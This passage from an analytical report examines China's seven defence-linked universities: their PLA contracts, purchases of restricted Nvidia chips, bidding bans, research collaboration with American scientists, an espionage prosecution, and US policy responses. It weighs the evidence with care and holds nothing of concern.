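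Most requests had small budgets and short deadlines, often three to six months, and none was for a major weapons system. Probasco and colleagues think the PLA was experimenting with prototypes and publishing unusually detailed requests to attract companies new to military work. They argue that the PLA is turning to the commercial sector because the conglomerates have struggled with this kind of technology. Award notices from the same period complicate that argument because the leading conglomerates each won more contracts than any company outside state ownership, and state-owned companies received the most money.

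The sequel is less useful for judging the seven universities because it does not cover who won the work. The strong demand for underwater detection suits Harbin Engineering University's expertise, but that doesn't prove the university won the work. Other researchers will also have trouble checking the findings, because the requests are no longer online and the paper leaves out references to individual documents, which are sensitive. It does invite readers to get in touch about sources.

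### The universities as buyers of chips

The seven universities also publish their own purchasing notices, which have become evidence in the American debate over AI chip exports. Nvidia, the Californian company that designs the most widely used AI chips, lists more than 120 Chinese firms as partners. In mid-2026 The Wire China compared that list with a database of Chinese procurement records and found that 19 of the partners had won bids since 2022 to supply five of the seven universities.

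One partner, the Suzhou subsidiary of the server maker Amax, won contracts worth more than ¥7 million (about $1 million) from four of the Seven Sons: Beihang, Harbin Institute of Technology, Northwestern Polytechnical and Nanjing University of Science and Technology. The largest, worth ¥3.25 million, was to supply the Nanjing university with servers whose chips matched Nvidia's specifications.

The records do not show that every deal included Nvidia products or that the suppliers delivered the goods. Nvidia said that companies in its partner network do not necessarily receive products from Nvidia. Some sales would also have been legal. All seven universities are on the US Entity List, but companies in China may still sell them certain less advanced Nvidia products made outside the United States.

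In *Chinese universities with military links bought Super Micro servers*, Baptista (2026) reported that Beihang announced in March 2026 that it had bought a workstation with four Nvidia A100 chips, which the United States restricts. Harbin Institute of Technology had bought a system with eight A100s, according to a July notice. The *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) by C4ADS, a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit networks, attributes China's continued access to restricted chips to illicit channels, opaque vendors and gaps in the rules, including resale through other countries.

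These purchases are good evidence that restricted hardware gets past American export controls, but weaker evidence of military research. The same server can train a student's image classifier or a missile's guidance software, and most of the records The Wire China reviewed list no intended use. Northwestern Polytechnical University did specify one, requesting servers to process data collected by drones, but even that could be civilian work.

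### The 2025 bidding bans

On 9 November 2025 the PLA barred three of the seven universities from bidding for its contracts, according to NTD's *China's Military Blacklists Elite Defense Universities* (2025). The PLA banned Beijing Institute of Technology permanently, and Harbin Institute of Technology and Harbin Engineering University for three years. It also banned Beijing Jiaotong University, which had won seven contracts in the CSET data, for two years, and an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences for three.

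The notices accused them of manipulating bids and transferring improper benefits in tenders for simulation modules and data-analysis algorithms. Within three days the PLA had removed the notices from its public list of penalties, but users could still find them through the website's search function.

NTD's account warrants some caution. It relies on notices reviewed by its sister outlet, The Epoch Times. Both outlets have roots in Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China has banned, and are hostile to the Communist Party. The article attributes the bans in one place to the Central Theater Command, which covers central China and Beijing, and in another to a bureau of the General Staff Department. The PLA abolished that department in 2016, and the second name may be a mistranslation of the command's own staff office.

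Similar cases make the report more believable. In January 2025 the PLA's cyberspace force banned two universities in Chengdu from military procurement for three years for rigging bids, according to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese universities given military procurement ban for rigging bidding process*. One was the University of Electronic Science and Technology of China, another of the 1961 defence schools. The PLA's Equipment Development Department had opened a wider inquiry in July 2023, asking the public to report procurement violations going back to 2017, according to AFP's *Chinese military dept launches procurement corruption probe* (2023). The Rocket Force alone later penalised 116 suppliers and 74 bid evaluators, Alcott Wei reported in 2025.

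The scope of the November bans is uncertain. The Chengdu universities could still sell to other branches of the PLA, and the three universities could too if the Central Theater Command acted only for itself. But the PLA can widen a local ban. SecurityWeek's *China's Top Cybersecurity Firms Hit by Mounting Military Procurement Bans* describes how the PLA suspended the security company TopSec from specific services in 2024, extended the suspension to all branches, and excluded it for life in January 2026. There has been no public report that the PLA has similarly extended the three universities' bans or ended them early.

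If the allegations are true, bidding data are weaker evidence of real competition, because some of the bidders named on an award notice may have agreed on the winner beforehand. The projects in the November notices closely resemble those in the CSET dataset, so some of the contracts in that dataset could have been rigged in the same way.

The bans also suggest that the PLA treats these universities partly as ordinary contractors, which must compete for some work and can lose access to it. The bans probably did not cut the universities off from the military. The research on cybersecurity companies reported by SecurityWeek found that the PLA still depended heavily on the firms it had punished.

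The universities also have military ties that do not depend on open tenders. ASPI's *Harbin Institute of Technology* records that the president of the PLA's Academy of Military Sciences visited the university in February 2025 to expand joint research and doctoral training. The following month, a PLA unit advertised research jobs on the university's careers website, with salaries of up to ¥1 million for top candidates.

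## Joint papers, foreign contacts and court cases

Foreign universities and governments have a more direct interest in the seven universities' work with researchers abroad than in their contracts at home. Most evidence of this collaboration comes from scientific journals. Three recent studies have tried to measure it. Only one was specifically about the seven, and it covered all their science papers. Another covered foreign contacts with defence key laboratories, the highest class of Chinese military research laboratory, at any institution. The third added up American grants credited in papers written with defence laboratories.

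### Papers by the seven

Murphy used Web of Science, a commercial index of journals, to find English-language science and engineering papers that researchers at the seven universities published from 2013 to 2022. He classified their coauthors by where they worked rather than by citizenship, so a Chinese citizen employed in Michigan counts as an American partner.

Most of the papers had no foreign coauthor. The share without one ranged from about 76 percent at Beijing Institute of Technology and Northwestern Polytechnical University to 89.7 percent at Harbin Institute of Technology, one of the most prolific of the seven. Murphy cites an estimate that 19 percent of papers from China as a whole had a foreign coauthor in 2022. By this rough comparison, Beijing Institute of Technology and Northwestern Polytechnical University are somewhat more international than the average Chinese institution,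 and Harbin Institute of Technology is much less so.

The United States was the seven universities' largest foreign partner on joint papers, followed in 2022 by the United Kingdom, Australia, Singapore and Canada. The number of joint papers with Americans rose for six years, then began to fall in 2019. The decline started in 2019 or 2020 at each of the seven and was steepest at Beihang and Northwestern Polytechnical.

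Murphy does not know what caused the decline. It began in 2019, and papers usually appear months or years after the work, so the visa restrictions of May 2020 cannot have started it, though they may have deepened it. He also did not check whether other Chinese universities saw the same decline, so it is unclear from his figures whether American scientists were avoiding the seven in particular or China in general.

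Electrical engineering, materials science, computer science and applied physics rank high at all seven universities. Only Harbin Engineering University also has a large output in marine engineering, ocean engineering and oceanography. The Chinese navy became one of its supervisors in 2007. Web of Science assigns these fields to whole journals, however, so they are a poor guide to what any single paper could be used for.

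The Chinese Academy of Sciences was the most frequent outside partner on joint papers for nearly all seven universities. Other leading Chinese partners tended to be nearby, such as Peking University and Tsinghua for the two universities in Beijing. Scientists seem to write papers with people near them, regardless of which ministry oversees those people.

Murphy lists several things that such counts miss:

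- Papers in Chinese are absent, along with the research networks behind them.
- Classified research does not appear in open journals at all.
- A shared byline does not show who led the work or whether the partners contributed equally.
- The index gives an author's current employer but not where he or she trained, so a Beihang graduate working elsewhere is invisible.
- Quantity is not quality, and colleagues in China told him that scientists there trade citations to make work look more important.

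Murphy's choice of index also makes it hard to see the growing ties between Chinese defence universities and Russian institutions, which ASPI found when it enlarged its database in 2025. Russia is not among the five leading partners in his 2022 figures, but an index of English-language papers would capture little of a shared campus or a doctoral exchange. Beijing Institute of Technology, for example, helped Moscow State University found a joint university in Shenzhen, which began teaching in 2017. Vladimir Putin visited Harbin Institute of Technology in May 2024.

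### Contacts with defence laboratories

In August 2026 CASI, the US Air Force institute that catalogues China's defence key laboratories, published a study of the laboratories' foreign contacts. It recorded 713 contacts between 2015 and 2025, of which 204, or 29 percent, were American. Greene, who covered the study for the Australian news site The Nightly, reported that several Western countries, including Australia, Britain and Canada, had higher rates of contact among fewer institutions. He singled out the University of Sydney for "long-term" cooperation with Chinese defence laboratories.

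This method can detect visits and exchanges that never produce a paper. But the total counts brief contacts together with years of cooperation, so it does not measure how much knowledge was transferred. An average of 65 contacts a year is also low for roughly a hundred laboratories and the whole world. The true number must be higher, because researchers can count only publicly disclosed contacts.

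The total also includes foreign ties of laboratories outside the seven universities. The seven own or share less than a quarter of the known laboratories, though they probably account for a larger share of the contacts, because university laboratories are more open than the rest.

### The $943.5 million in American grants

In a study hosted by the Institute for Security and Development Policy in Stockholm, Stoff and colleagues linked at least $943.5 million in US federal research funding to work with Chinese defence laboratories. This is the largest figure in the debate, but it is not an amount that the United States gave to China.

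They began with a list of more than 200 laboratories known or suspected to do defence work, and collected every Chinese and English version of their names. They then searched Dimensions, another database of publications, for papers from January 2019 to July 2025 that had at least one author at such a laboratory and at least one at an American institution. They dropped papers with more than 15 authors, assuming that people on such long lists may barely have dealt with one another. After they checked each laboratory's status, 1,793 papers and 45 laboratories remained.

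Of those papers, 313 acknowledged money from the US National Science Foundation (NSF), Department of Defense, Department of Energy or National Institutes of Health. Stoff and colleagues looked up the grant numbers on a government spending website and added up the amounts. The NSF, which mostly pays for basic research, accounted for $676.5 million, or 72 percent of the total.

The grants went to American researchers and institutions. The sum includes the full value of each grant, not just the part that paid for the joint paper. If a professor in Texas has a $5 million grant that leads to 40 papers, and one of them has a coauthor at a defence laboratory in Xi'an, the method adds $5 million to the total. Since the average is about $3 million for each of the 313 papers, the total probably measures mostly the size of the research programmes that produced them.

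Stoff and colleagues stress that their total is too low. It does understate the value of all the grants connected with such papers, because they could not find amounts for ten grants, they left out the contracts for running national laboratories, and some authors may not have acknowledged their funding. But it almost certainly overstates what American taxpayers spent on the joint research.

The Chinese laboratories may have gained knowledge from the joint research. The study describes American work on car radar with Chinese coauthors who were also studying how to jam and deceive radar. A coauthor learns about failed attempts and unpublished methods as well as the results that anyone can read in the finished paper. The study did not try to assess whether any particular paper advanced a weapon.

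Four laboratories account for 37 percent of the papers, and two of them belong to the seven.

| Laboratory | Parent institution | Papers with US coauthors | Papers crediting US federal funding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Powder Metallurgy | Central South University | 285 | 80 |
| Solidification Processing | Northwestern Polytechnical University | 213 | 49 |
| Advanced Welding and Joining | Harbin Institute of Technology | 102 | 25 |
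| Computational Physics | China Academy of Engineering Physics | 62 | 22 |

The first row shows a weakness in the study. Stoff and colleagues say they included only laboratories the Chinese government designates as defence laboratories, but concede that no current authoritative source uses the term "national defence" for the powder metallurgy laboratory. They included it because it works for the PLA and members of its research team have led defence programmes, some classified. Those may be good reasons to be wary of the laboratory, but they do not show that the government designates it as a defence laboratory. It and the Harbin welding laboratory, whose status is also disputable, account for more than a fifth of all the papers.

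A university's paper count may reflect one scientist's collaborations more than the university's policies. The University of Tennessee, Knoxville, had 88 of these papers, more than any other American university, and most came from one senior professor's long partnership with the group at Central South.

Stoff and colleagues expected the number of joint papers to fall in 2024 and 2025 after years of official warnings, but found only a modest drop. This is compatible with the decline that Murphy found, because his data end in 2022 and cover everything the seven publish. American scientists may have cut back on work with the seven overall while a few established partnerships with defence laboratories continued.

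The choice of what to count affects the result more than any of these details. Before narrowing the search to designated laboratories, Stoff counted about 27,000 papers Americans wrote from 2019 to January 2025 with Chinese institutions that belonged to the military or supported defence research. That is 15 times as many as in the narrower search, over nearly the same period.

### The case of Xu Yanjun

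Court records, unlike lists of publications, can show intent. The best-known case involving one of the seven universities is that of Xu Yanjun, an officer in the Jiangsu provincial branch of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service. According to the US Justice Department, from at least 2013 he sought out experts at leading aviation companies and brought them to China, often on the pretext of giving a university lecture.

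One of them was an engineer at GE Aviation, an American company that makes jet engines with lightweight composite fan blades. In 2017 Nanjing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics invited him to speak, and he gave a talk there that June. His hosts paid his travel costs and a fee. They also introduced him to Xu, who used a false name and claimed to work for a provincial association that promoted science and technology.

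The FBI confronted the engineer later that year, and he agreed to cooperate. Xu then asked him for details of GE's design process and for a list of the files on his work computer. They arranged to meet in Belgium, where police arrested Xu in April 2018. Belgium extradited him that October, which made him the first Chinese intelligence officer brought to the United States for trial. In November 2021 a jury in Cincinnati convicted him of conspiring and attempting to commit economic espionage and steal trade secrets. A judge sentenced him to 20 years in prison a year later, and an appeals court upheld the conviction in August 2024. President Joe Biden granted him clemency that November, and he returned to China in an exchange for Americans held there.

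In this case, an intelligence officer used one of the seven universities as cover, with help from people inside it. The engineer was a company employee who had come to give a talk, not a research partner, so a rule against joint papers would not have stopped the officer.

We cannot calculate a rate of misconduct from a handful of such cases, because nobody knows how many foreign contacts the seven universities have had or in how many of them someone broke the law. Prosecutors see only what investigators detect, and they can try only people they can arrest. Xu came to court because he travelled to Belgium, while most of his colleagues presumably stay in China.

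Charges can also exaggerate the problem. Prosecutors accused Anming Hu, another University of Tennessee scientist, of hiding his ties to a Beijing university, but a federal judge acquitted him in 2021. Most of the cooperation that worries critics is legal. Stoff and colleagues name American institutions but state that they do not accuse any of them of a crime.

### Judging the university or judging the project

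ASPI includes all seven universities in its tracker of what it calls defence universities, and rates them "very high" risk, its top category. Murphy regards the seven as "neither civilian Chinese universities nor purely military academies". He accepts that working with them is riskier than usual, but wants American universities to consider the project, the people and the field before deciding whether to do so.

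He has practical reasons as well as principled ones. Chinese citizens earned 17 percent of the science and engineering doctorates that American universities awarded in 2020, and Chinese institutions are the leading foreign partners of American scientists. He also appeals to a 1985 Reagan administration directive, which held that fundamental research should stay unrestricted as far as possible and that the government should classify whatever it needed to keep secret. He also worries about the effect of general suspicion. In a survey he cites, 72 percent of US-based scientists of Chinese origin did not feel safe as academic researchers.

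Collaborations are hard to judge individually because the English names of defence laboratories seldom reveal what they are. Staff at ten of the Energy Department's national laboratories wrote papers with Chinese defence laboratories, even though the national laboratories have their own counterintelligence offices. The NSF also pays a group of 11 universities to lead national efforts on research security. Six of them were each listed on at least ten such papers, and Texas A&M was listed on 49. Stoff and colleagues conclude that these institutions either did not check the projects or ignored what they found, though the institutions may have examined the projects and found them harmless.

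Governments have mostly chosen blanket measures. The oldest is the Entity List, under which the US Commerce Department requires a licence for specified exports to listed organisations. All seven universities are on the list, Beihang and Northwestern Polytechnical since 2001 and the other five since 2020. The list restricts goods, software and unpublished technology, but does not prohibit writing papers with a listed university.

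There is a good case for listing a whole university when the concern is equipment, because an exporter cannot tell which laboratory will use a server after delivery, and the university can quickly move it from a civilian department to a military project. A licence requirement also allows exceptions. The list's main weakness is enforcement, since restricted Nvidia chips have reached Beihang and Harbin.

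In a May 2020 proclamation, President Donald Trump barred Chinese citizens from entering the United States for graduate study or research if they had worked at, studied at or done research for a body that "implements or supports" military-civil fusion. Undergraduates are exempt. The proclamation has no expiry date, and the Biden administration left it in force.

It does not name any universities. CSET concluded that the seven were probably among those affected, and Murphy says it effectively suspended visas for their students, alumni and employees. The wording could cover many more universities, because the Chinese government has told every university in its Double First-Class plan to take part in fusion. The Secretary of State has broad discretion over whom it covers.

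Defenders of a visa rule based on where someone studied can point out that people take their skills with them, and that a consular officer is unlikely to find out in an interview what an engineer did in a Chinese laboratory. Defence scholarships also bind some students to an arms company. But most graduates of the seven universities take civilian jobs, so the rule will exclude many people who were never going to work on weapons. That objection is weaker for people with doctorates, who join the defence sector more often.

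Some universities, including the Université libre de Bruxelles (ULB) in Belgium, have set their own bans on partnership. A ban makes more sense for a single university than for a country, because few universities employ people who can trace a laboratory through Chinese-language websites, and a fixed rule spares a young researcher from having to refuse a senior colleague's contact. But a ban also stops harmless projects. Murphy left the social sciences and humanities out of his analysis because he thinks their risks are quite different, and a ban on whole institutions would end cooperation in those fields too.

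Stoff and colleagues take a middle position. They would rule out collaboration with institutions, or parts of institutions, that belong to the military, answer to a state arms company or have an official defence designation. This would exclude the solidification laboratory in Xi'an, but not necessarily the rest of its university. They go further than most blanket measures in one way: they want Congress to pass the SAFE Research Act, which would deny federal science funding to Americans who collaborate with specified foreign bodies.

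### Beyond the seven

In July 2026 the Pentagon added Fudan University and Shanghai Jiao Tong University to its list of foreign institutions that raise research-security concerns. Neither answers to MIIT. Shanghai Jiao Tong belonged to the 1961 group and still wins military contracts, which explains its inclusion. Fudan, a comprehensive university in Shanghai, has no such history.

China Daily's *Pentagon list threatens US science edge* (2026) quoted experts who called the expansion a significant shift in American science policy and expected it to seriously harm American research. A few days earlier, the state-owned newspaper's *US urged to end research cooperation curbs* (2026) reported calls for Washington to drop its restrictions. The Chinese government has an obvious interest in this argument, but Murphy, writing from Harvard in 2024, made much the same point about lost talent and research.

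The Pentagon's decision weakens the case for treating the seven as a separate category. If military research is the reason for caution, ownership by MIIT is a poor test, because it misses Shanghai Jiao Tong and the metallurgists at Central South. But a list based on military research has no obvious cutoff, because more than 150 Chinese universities hold permits for classified weapons work. As the list grows, complying with it does more harm to American science, and a university learns less about a particular partner from finding it listed.
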